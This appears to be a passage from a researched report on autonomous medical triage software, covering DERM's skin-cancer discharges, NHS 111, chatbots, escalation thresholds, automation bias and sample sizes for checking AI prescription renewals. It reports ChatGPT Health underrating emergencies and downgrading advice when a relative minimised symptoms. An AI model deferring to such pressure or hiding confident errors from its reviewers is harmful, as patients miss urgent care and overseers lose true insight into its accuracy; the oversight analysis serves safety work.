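The 99.8% is also misleading because it isn't limited to lesions that DERM would have cleared. Edge Health counted 59 melanomas among 26,944 lesions that DERM had not labelled melanoma, but these included lesions that DERM labelled as another cancer or precancer and sent to a dermatologist. DERM would have sent the patient home for 40 of the 59 melanomas. It labelled 19,851 lesions as neither melanoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, and must have labelled fewer than that benign. The rate among lesions it cleared was therefore at least 20 melanomas per 10,000, or about 30 cancers per 10,000 with squamous cell carcinomas included. Of the 40 melanomas, 25 were at an early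 stage and had not yet invaded deeper layers of the skin.

The company's 99.5% figure is the most useful one for a patient because it covers every skin cancer. Stanciuc (2026) reports it in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, along with the company's estimate that DERM could free about 27,000 appointments a year in one English region. If each freed appointment represents one cleared patient, the remaining 0.5% would be roughly 135 people with skin cancer sent home each year.

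Dermatologists miss cancers too. Among biopsied lesions in North West England, DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while dermatologists gave cancer as their leading diagnosis for 88.5%. This comparison slightly favours the software, because the dermatologists had been suspicious enough to order all those biopsies. NICE reviewed two studies comparing DERM with dermatologists and found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, though neither study was designed to show equivalence.

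### Finding the patients who went home

Once a hospital drops the second read, it usually learns of a missed cancer only if the patient returns. Edge Health found 24 lesions that DERM had assessed and that patients brought back after a dermatologist had discharged them. The average gap between discharge and return was 16 months, and some lesions may have changed in the meantime. The health department's evaluation looked for patients who returned within six months and found no incorrect discharges, but the 16-month average suggests six months is too short. One hospital planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask about any concerns, which would at least reach people who hadn't thought of coming back.

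Missing outcomes are also a problem for the published accuracy figures. NICE notes that the company had data on 85,955 lesions but could use only 27,747 to calculate sensitivity, mainly because the rest lacked a final diagnosis or came from older software. In a critical commentary on the study by Thomas and colleagues, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raised the problem of patients lost from the data. Thomas and colleagues conceded in their *Response* that this point was partly correct, but denied that it substantially undermined the results.

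Even when a patient isn't discharged, the software can put them in the wrong queue. In North West England, DERM labelled three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun damage that sometimes turns into cancer. The trust there saw these patients urgently, but Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a trust that gives actinic keratosis low priority might have seen them much later.

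### NICE's conditions

In its August 2024 draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE called for more research before the NHS could use the DERM software. The final guidance, in May 2025, allowed its use for three years while the company gathers evidence. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy, and the company must report to NICE each year. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't provide the evidence.

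NICE also requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. In the two comparative studies, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. Edge Health found no missed melanomas among 976 lesions on darker skin, but skin cancer is rare in these patients, so there may have been few or none to miss. The rule depends on staff recording skin colour. In Birmingham, they had not recorded it for 63% of lesions assessed by the older version of the software and 35% of those assessed by the newer one.

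NICE was less sure that DERM would save time. Estimates of its specificity run from 42% to 73%, so about a quarter to more than half of people without cancer would still need a dermatologist. Others would move from the urgent queue to the routine one, because DERM recognises only a few harmless conditions and cannot treat any. Someone with psoriasis, for example, might have got a diagnosis and a prescription at an urgent appointment.

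Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* study is meant to settle these questions. It will use the records of at least 200,000 adults to compare autonomous DERM, DERM with human review, dermatologists working from photographs, and direct urgent referral. The unit lists the study as still in set-up, more than a year into NICE's three-year period.

The NHS has not waited for it. Stanciuc reports that all 18 trusts in the South East were to start using autonomous DERM from autumn 2026, which adds 9 million people to the area it covers. In June, Skin Analytics (2026) announced certification for DERM Zero, which makes autonomous assessments from standard smartphone photographs, without the magnifying lens that DERM previously needed. The accuracy figures above are based on images that trained staff took with that lens, so they are weak evidence of how well the new version will work.

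### Telephone triage and GP appointments

DERM answers one question about one photograph. General triage software has to handle any complaint, usually from the patient's description alone, and its designers tend to compensate by making it cautious.

NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems, uses rule-based software called NHS Pathways. A call handler, who is usually not a clinician, reads out the questions and enters the caller's answers. The questions begin with signs of an emergency and move on to less serious possibilities only once the answers make an emergency unlikely. The software then chooses an outcome, such as an ambulance, an emergency department, a GP within a set number of hours or care at home.

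These rules send many people to hospital who may not need to go. Anderson and Roland (BMJ Open, 2015) studied about 1,500 callers whom NHS 111 had directed to an emergency department and whose cases a GP then reviewed. The GPs sent roughly three-quarters of them elsewhere. Some of the GPs may have been wrong, so this isn't an exact rate of over-triage, but the difference is large. Turner and colleagues (2013) found that ambulance callouts rose by about 3% in the first 111 pilots.

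NHS 111 now has clinicians check many of the software's less urgent referrals to an ambulance or emergency department before they take effect. This saves ambulance trips, but it can't catch a caller who was wrongly told to stay at home, because the check only covers callers the software would send to hospital. DERM's second read, by contrast, covered the patients the software would have sent home.

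Rapid Health's Smart Triage does a similar job for GP practices. Patients answer questions online, and the software decides how urgent the problem is and offers a suitable appointment, usually without staff involvement. At the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden, the wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three. The shorter wait is a benefit, but it doesn't show how often the software gave a late appointment to someone who needed an early one. Caution is less wasteful here than at NHS 111, because an unnecessary early appointment costs less than an unnecessary ambulance, but the appointment still takes a slot from another patient.

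### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon, a London company, offered a symptom-checking chatbot alongside video appointments with NHS GPs. In 2018 it announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for trainee GPs, where the average pass mark was 72%. In the company's own study of 100 invented cases, the software's triage advice was safe 97% of the time, compared with 93% for doctors.

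Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in the Lancet that the study offered no convincing evidence that the software would do better than doctors in a realistic situation. Doctors, who know which details matter, had entered the symptoms, but the public would be using the product. David Watkins, an NHS consultant, published examples in which the chatbot failed to suggest a heart attack for symptoms that could well have been caused by one. Babylon had been able to put the checker on the market as a lowest-risk device, which allowed the company to certify it itself. DERM, by contrast, needed certification from an outside body before NHS hospitals could use it autonomously.

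Babylon collapsed in 2023 because it ran out of money, so its failure is little evidence about the software's safety. Symptom checkers at the time generally erred towards caution. When Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them in 2015, they gave the right advice for 80% of emergencies but only 33% of problems people could treat at home. Sending most minor problems to a doctor increases the demand for doctors, which symptom checkers were supposed to reduce.

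### Language models

A general chatbot can't refuse anyone an appointment, but if it tells a user to wait and the user does, no clinician sees the case.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it soon afterwards and published the results in Nature Medicine. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 responses with doctors' judgments of how urgent each case was.

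ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, when a friend or relative had minimised the symptoms, it was much more likely to change its advice, usually to less urgent care. It also did badly on the mildest cases, so its missed emergencies were not simply the result of avoiding unnecessary referrals.

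The 52% doesn't show how often real users get dangerous advice. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, only some of them emergencies, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the result. The cases were also complete and written in a clinician's words. A real user might get worse advice by leaving out the decisive symptom, or better advice by answering follow-up questions.

Bean and colleagues tested that difference directly in a randomised trial, also published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the scenarios on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. Participants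 who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 45%, no better than the control group. Those using the models often gave them too little information or didn't follow their good advice.

This trial is closer to real use, though the participants were healthy people acting out a script. Someone with real chest pain can describe it in more detail and has a stronger reason to act. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also well out of date, and a better model might prompt users for the missing details. Measuring under-triage among real users would require linking their conversations to later hospital records, much as REAL-DERM plans to follow skin cancer patients through the NHS.

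## When should the software pass a case to a human, and does the handover work?

Most of the services described so far pass some cases to a person. This protects patients only if the software passes on the right cases and the person decides them well. Contracts and device labels deal mainly with which cases the software should pass on.

### Five kinds of escalation rule

| The software escalates when | What the rule can catch | What it misses |
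|---|---|---|
| The case is outside its scope | Patients the designers excluded in advance, such as a child in a service for adults | Excluded cases that nobody recognises, like the two melanomas under normal-looking skin that clinic staff submitted to DERM |
| Data are missing or contradictory | Visible gaps, such as a blurred photograph of the retina | A record that is complete, consistent and out of date |
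| A named danger sign appears | Known hazards, such as suicidal thoughts in a patient renewing an antidepressant | Dangers that nobody listed or the patient does not mention |
| The software is unsure | Borderline cases, such as a faint shadow on an X-ray | Mistakes the software makes with confidence |
| A person asks | Facts the software never had, such as a pharmacist's memory of the patient | Problems that the person has no reason to suspect |

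Rules based on exclusions, required data and danger signs cover only the problems that someone foresaw and listed. A confidence rule needs no list, so it can catch a case that nobody expected, provided the software's confidence drops on that case.

When data are missing, the software can also ask for them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models on invented cases in which they can decide, request a missing fact or hand over to a clinician. Separating the last two options revealed differences between models that were hidden when they could only answer or abstain. In a refill service, if a patient hasn't said whether she is pregnant, the software should ask her. If her last potassium result is missing, she probably can't supply it, so the case should go to a clinician.

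### Setting a confidence threshold

Many programs attach a confidence score to each answer. A language model can produce one by answering the same question several times, with the score depending on how many answers agree. The service then picks a threshold and escalates every case that scores below it. If *N* cases arrive, *K* of them score at or above the threshold, and the software gets *W* of those *K* wrong, then:

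share escalated = 1 − *K* ÷ *N*

error rate among the cases kept = *W* ÷ *K*

Suppose a clinic's software handles 1,000 cases a day and would get 80 of them wrong if it decided them all.

| Escalate below | Cases escalated | Wrong decisions among cases kept | Error rate among cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% |
| 60% confidence | 80 | 40 of 920 | 4.3% |
| 90% confidence | 200 | 16 of 800 | 2.0% |
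| 98% confidence | 400 | 6 of 600 | 1.0% |

If the reviewers can take only 200 cases a day, the clinic has to set the threshold at 90% and accept an error rate of 2%, so its staffing in effect determines the error rate. Reaching 1% would take another 200 reviews a day and catch only ten more errors, or one for every 20 reviews, compared with one for every two in the first 80 reviews.

If the clinic raised the threshold to 98% without hiring anyone, the queue would grow by 200 cases a day, and 1,000 patients would be waiting after five days. The clinic could instead limit the software to 500 cases a day, about 200 of which would go to reviewers.

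The table also assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they receive. At the 90% threshold, they receive 64 of the 80 mistakes. If they miss a quarter of those, another 16 wrong decisions get through, in addition to the 16 that the software doesn't pass to them.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out how the threshold for escalating a case should change with the queue for human review. In the paper's model, the software should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *M* ÷ *C*, where *C* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the cost of one more review, including the delay it adds for later cases. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 95%. If a long queue raises the cost of a review to 20, the threshold falls to 80%. Once the queue is full, the software has to decide every new case itself.

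That policy minimises total cost, but a patient who would reach a doctor on a quiet morning might get the software's answer on a busy one. A regulator could reasonably forbid this and make the service stop accepting patients when it is busy instead.

### Why a threshold misses confident mistakes

Suppose the same clinic starts to see 20 patients a day with a rare disease that the software never learned to recognise. They replace 20 patients whom it used to classify correctly, and it labels the new patients healthy with 99% confidence. At the 90% threshold, the errors it doesn't escalate rise from 16 to 36 a day, or 4.5% of the 800 cases it decides itself. It still escalates 200 cases a day, so the reviewers notice nothing. To find the 20 patients, they would have to read all 600 of the software's most confident cases.

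The clinic may never learn of the problem, because it gets correct answers only for the cases that reviewers see. Saketos and colleagues point out that an overoptimistic estimate of the software's accuracy can persist because the software stops sending the cases that would reveal the error. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate and sends many cases to reviewers until the reviewers' answers justify sending fewer.

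Language models are prone to this kind of overconfidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five of them and found that they often remained highly confident when important clinical information was missing. Prompts that stressed uncertainty made no meaningful difference. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a small open model, Qwen3-14B, declined to answer only 1.3% of the questions in one test, although it got more than a third of them wrong. Larger models may do better, but having ordinary code check for missing data is safer because the check doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

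According to research summarised in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), letting a model abstain can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when its confidence scores look accurate overall.

### Learning when to defer

A simple threshold passes cases to a clinician based only on how likely the software is to be right. But some cases are hard for clinicians too, and passing those on helps little. In an approach called learning to defer, researchers train a program to predict whether the software or a clinician will do better on each case.

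CoDoC, which Google researchers published in Nature Medicine in 2023, is an early example of a system that decides when diagnostic software should pass a case to a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic software unchanged and learns from past cases, using the software's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. For each score, it estimates how often the software and the clinicians were right. Because cancers are rare and the estimates are noisy, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. It then passes a case to a clinician if the score falls in the range where clinicians did better.

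The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, it detected as many cancers with 25% fewer false positives and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. It improved on only three of five commercial products for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly.

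Google DeepMind (2023) called these medical settings "hypothetical". The clinicians' decisions came from old records, so CoDoC never handed a case to anyone.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI advice. Ordinary learning to defer, in which the software either decides a case itself or passes it to a radiologist without advice, was right 92.0% of the time. This was the same as the software alone and almost the same as the radiologists alone. The researchers then added a third option, passing the X-ray to a radiologist together with the software's advice. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

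That is a large gain, but it comes from a small dataset and from the best of many versions. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' answers into one imaginary reader, so a real radiologist might not do as well. Ordinary learning to defer did help on two larger datasets.

### What clinicians do when the software defers

Simulations like CoDoC's assume that a clinician who receives a case decides as if the software did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians made treatment decisions for written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination.

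Each clinician first worked alone. Half then saw all the software's predictions. For the other half, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced any prediction that was likely to mislead. The table covers the conditions on which the software would have deferred.

| | No software | Misleading predictions shown | Software defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
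| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferring prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the missing one. If so, the effect could be smaller when software hands over a whole case, as a refill service does.

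Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. Experience or training might therefore help, but the study was too small to confirm the difference.

### Automation bias

A case often reaches the reviewer with the software's provisional answer attached. If the software escalated the case because its confidence was low, that answer is more likely than usual to be wrong, and the reviewer has to avoid being swayed by it.

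In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Radiology, 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
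|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also notes that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

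Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice fixed a mistake in only 29. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from the software influenced inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones, though only nine readers took part.

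Reviewers can also relax when the software flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study of ten NHS breast-screening readers in which the software had missed some of the cancers. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias.

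Citations can help a reviewer check an answer, but they also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model's answer was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when no source seemed to support it.

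Handing a case to a physician may not improve the decision if the software diagnoses better than the physician. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial from the same year in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Too many alerts

A rule that escalates too readily wastes reviewers' time and gives them reason to expect that the next case will be harmless. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Despite the many false alerts, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

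That check measured the alerts, not how staff responded, so it is only indirect evidence of overload. Users' complaints about the MiniMed 670G insulin pump's alarms are more direct evidence. By comparison, physicians considered most escalations from Utah's refill software appropriate.

### Reviewing an AI's consultations

If software refers every case to a physician, it doesn't need to recognise the difficult ones. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. The chatbot interviewed patients by text but was not allowed to give them a diagnosis or advice, and a second program checked that each reply complied. The chatbot then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician could later edit and send the message or arrange a follow-up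 consultation.

Physicians reviewed a chatbot's messages to patients, who were played by actors, in 60 scenarios. They sent the message in 93.3% of the scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only four scenarios and made it worse in 13. The review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation, and the physicians found it demanding.

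The chatbot's first diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, so the physicians had little room to improve it. They also couldn't question the patient, and many of their edits only shortened the notes. They did reliably correct details the chatbot had made up, but their review was a weaker safeguard than a physician's signature suggests.

The physicians reviewed each case before the patient received any advice, so the system was decision support. The trial is therefore weak evidence for Utah's later phases, when physicians review renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy. Reviewing a long batch of finished cases could be even harder.

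### Which handovers have evidence behind them?

Breast screening has the best evidence. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Sánchez reports that radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI supports using software to direct radiologists' attention but not to replace them.

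A later study let the software close cases alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but so did the share of women called back for more tests. Both studies measured the software and the radiologists together, on real patients.

The IDx-DR trial gives some support to passing cases with unreadable data to a human, because several of the patients whose photographs the software could not use needed a referral.

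The danger signs in Utah's contracts have much less evidence behind them. Legion's list is precise but has not yet been tested on patients. Doctronic's contract sets no response time for urgent cases, whereas the operator of Mo, a medical chatbot described by Vedadi and colleagues, requires a general practitioner to rate every reply within 15 minutes and lets the doctor take over the conversation.

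Letting people ask for a human is the least tested way to trigger a handover. Utah gives patients and pharmacists the right to do this, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do so when a case needs a human.

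## How much checking is enough, before and after the supervisor is removed?

Under Doctronic's original contract, physicians had to check renewals for 250 patients in advance and 1,000 afterwards, and then check only a sample. The contract doesn't explain these numbers, which are large enough to expose common mistakes but too small to rule out rare ones.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no harmful ones. Software that averages one harmful renewal in 250 would still produce that result more than a third of the time.

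To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, let *p* be the chance that any one renewal is harmful. The chance that *n* renewals in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

If none of *n* patients had a given adverse event, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than 3 ÷ *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

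| Cases with no harm | Highest plausible rate | Or about |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

A regulator can also choose the worst rate it would tolerate and read the number of cases needed from the table. If one case is harmful, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so about 4,700 cases are needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

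The result is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a drug with 250 clean renewals isn't necessarily four times as dangerous as one with 1,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They prefer to combine the count with existing knowledge, which for refills might include the error rate of ordinary clinics. That is reasonable for a familiar treatment, but a company and its regulator could start from very different assumptions about new software.

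The rule also treats every case as a separate test. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If a patient forgets to mention her kidney disease, that omission could cause errors in all three renewals. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, and each patient's renewals were either all right or all wrong, the limit would be 2.4% instead of 1.2%. Utah's amended rule requires 250 prescriptions in each drug group, so repeat patients could raise the limit there.

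A clean record for a whole group of drugs also doesn't prove much about each drug in it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only ten of the 250 prescriptions were for one drug and all ten were fine, the harmful rate for that drug could still be as high as 26% by the exact formula.

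While a physician approves every renewal, the number of renewals that physicians block is a better guide to what the software would do alone than the number of adverse events. Doctronic has publicly reported no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic, but that record reflects the software and the physician working together.

### How firm is a 98% pass mark?

Luck also affects whether Legion's software meets the agreement rates that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires, which are more than 98% in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000. If clinicians agree with the software on 245 of 250 requests (exactly 98%), the 95% confidence interval, or the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 95.4% to 99.1%. Clinicians would disagree with the software on 46 of every 1,000 requests at the low end of that range and on nine at the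 high end.

The chance of passing each test depends on the software's true rate of agreement:

| True agreement | Chance of passing the first test (at most 4 disagreements in 250) | Chance of passing the second (at most 9 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3% | Under 1% |
| 97% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second test is much better at keeping out mediocre software, but the software is already acting alone during the test, and clinicians review the 1,000 requests only afterwards. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would typically reach its tenth disagreement, and so fail, after about 330 requests. If the state waited for all 1,000 before counting disagreements, about 670 more patients would use software that had already failed.

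Clinical trials often avoid this with a stopping rule written in advance. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, says researchers should consider stopping once there is at least a 90% probability that serious adverse events affect more than 4% of patients. Its table sets that threshold at two events if the trial has 13 to 27 patients, seven if it has 99 to 117, and 14 if it has 240 to 260.

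A limit of 4% would be far too high for prescription renewals. With a limit of 1%, the same method would raise an alarm at two harmful renewals in the first 100, five in the first 250 or 14 in the first 1,000. Doctronic's contract does not set any such thresholds.

### Why agreement isn't safety

The arithmetic so far works only if reviewers can recognise a bad decision, but a physician who reads only the software's notes is missing whatever information the software was missing. Alan Smith of Utah's medical board pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. If the patient doesn't know she has an ulcer, 1,000 more reviews of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. It would be more useful to give some reviewers the patient's full medical record and count how often they change their minds.

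Reviewers also differ. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether patients had suffered an adverse event. Their sensitivity averaged 65% but ranged from 6% to 93%, and their specificity averaged 82%. These figures are estimates from a statistical model of the reviewers' ratings, and they may not apply to judging refills, which is a different task.

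If they did, finding rare errors would be very hard. Given 3,000 renewals, three of them harmful, an average reviewer would catch about two of the harmful ones but also object to roughly 540 sound ones, and someone would then have to find the two harmful renewals among all those objections.

Utah now expects companies to publish quarterly reports that compare how often reviewers disagree with the software and how often they disagree with each other, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If two physicians working separately agree on only 90% of renewals, but reviewers agree with the software on 98%, some of that agreement may come from automation bias. The state could test for this by hiding the software's recommendation from some of the reviewers.

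The most dangerous disagreements should have their own limit. But even if none occur in 250 cases, their true rate could be 1 in 83, regardless of the software's overall score.

### How large a sample finds a rare fault?

In the last phase of Doctronic's contract, physicians check 5–10% of renewals. Suppose the software has a fault that affects one renewal in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one example in *m* randomly chosen renewals is:

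1 − 0.999ᵐ

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 checks. Physicians would have done that many after 30,000 renewals with a 10% sample, or after 60,000 with a 5% sample.

The software completed fewer than 600 renewals in the pilot's first nine months. At that pace, 30,000 renewals would take more than 37 years, and the contract can last at most two years. A 10% sample of 600 renewals would have a 6% chance of including the fault. Even checking all 600 would raise the chance only to 45%.

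A company that starts with a small sample should expect to find common faults but miss most rare ones. If a fault affects one renewal in 20, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including an example.

Checking more of the riskier cases improves the odds of catching a faulty renewal. A busier service might handle 10,000 renewals, of which 1,000 are for high-risk drugs such as blood thinners. Suppose ten of the 10,000 are faulty and physicians have time to check 1,000. They could check 10% of all renewals, or they could check 500 of the high-risk renewals and 500 of the other 9,000.

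| Where the ten faults are | Chance of finding at least one with an even 10% sample | With half the checks on high-risk drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight high-risk, two ordinary | 65% | 99.7% |
| One high-risk, nine ordinary | 65% | 70% |
| All ordinary | 65% | 44% |

Physicians who concentrate their checks on the drugs the designers consider risky are almost certain to find the faults without extra work if the designers are right. But if all the faults are among drugs that everyone thought safe, physicians are less likely to find them than with an even sample, which is a good reason to keep checking some ordinary renewals at random.

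Anyone who reports an error rate from such a sample has to correct for how physicians chose the cases. Suppose the physicians find four faulty renewals, all high-risk. They checked half of the high-risk renewals, so the best estimate is eight faults among all 10,000 renewals, or 0.08%. The uncorrected rate, four in the 1,000 sampled, would be 0.4%.

Software can also help choose which cases physicians review. In its proposal, part of its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises that a language model will review every patient interaction. A model can read all 10,000 conversations, which no realistic number of physicians could do, and send the suspicious ones to a physician. But it reads the same conversation as the software it is checking, so it can't detect an ulcer the patient never mentioned. If the two models are similar, they may also make the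 same mistakes.

### Following patients afterwards

Some errors become visible only after the patient has taken the drug for a while. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Utah reported no serious incidents after about three months, which was too soon to reveal much of the slow harm that the Utah Medical Licensing Board feared.

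The most direct remedy is to link each renewal to later laboratory results, hospital admissions and deaths, as planned for skin cancer in the REAL-DERM study. The results would be hard to interpret, because people who take these drugs fall ill anyway.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports a safety study of an inhaled painkiller that faced this problem. The study planned for 1,250 patients, the same as the total in the first two phases of Doctronic's contract. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases among these patients, so they added a control group of similar size, and then a larger one from another period.

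Refills would need a control group for the same reason. Suppose 1% of people who renew a blood thinner at a clinic go to hospital with bleeding within six months, and the software doubles that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group. That is nearly four times the number of renewals the Utah pilot completed in nine months for all drugs combined.

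Utah asks each company for an annual report on safety and possible benefits, such as fewer emergency visits, but its published process doesn't mention a control group. Without one, a fall in emergency visits might only mean that healthier patients chose the service.

### What incident reports miss

Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint, and about any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", so it will report a harm only if someone has connected it with the renewal.

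Drug-safety analysts know they hear about only some of the harm. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes testing a conclusion by multiplying the number of observed cases by up to ten. One report of harm among 600 renewals would be a rate of 0.17%, but the true rate might be as high as 1.7%. This correction doesn't help when there are no reports, because the result is still zero.

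Regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. These reports are more useful for finding out that a problem exists. One detailed report of a patient who bled after a prescription renewal could reveal a missing screening question that months of random checks had not.

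Device makers have stricter duties. US rules require them to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about some malfunctions. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging whether the devices were safe and effective. A report usually starts when someone notices a failure, and people may never notice that software is gradually becoming less accurate.

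Recalls show some of the problems that companies and the FDA find. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which supports heavier checking early. The other 890 devices may have been sound, or nobody may have checked them closely enough to find a fault.

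### When the patients change

Software can get worse even if nobody alters it, because the patients it is used on change, which engineers call drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts after the arrival of Covid-19 patients led to false warnings, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021.

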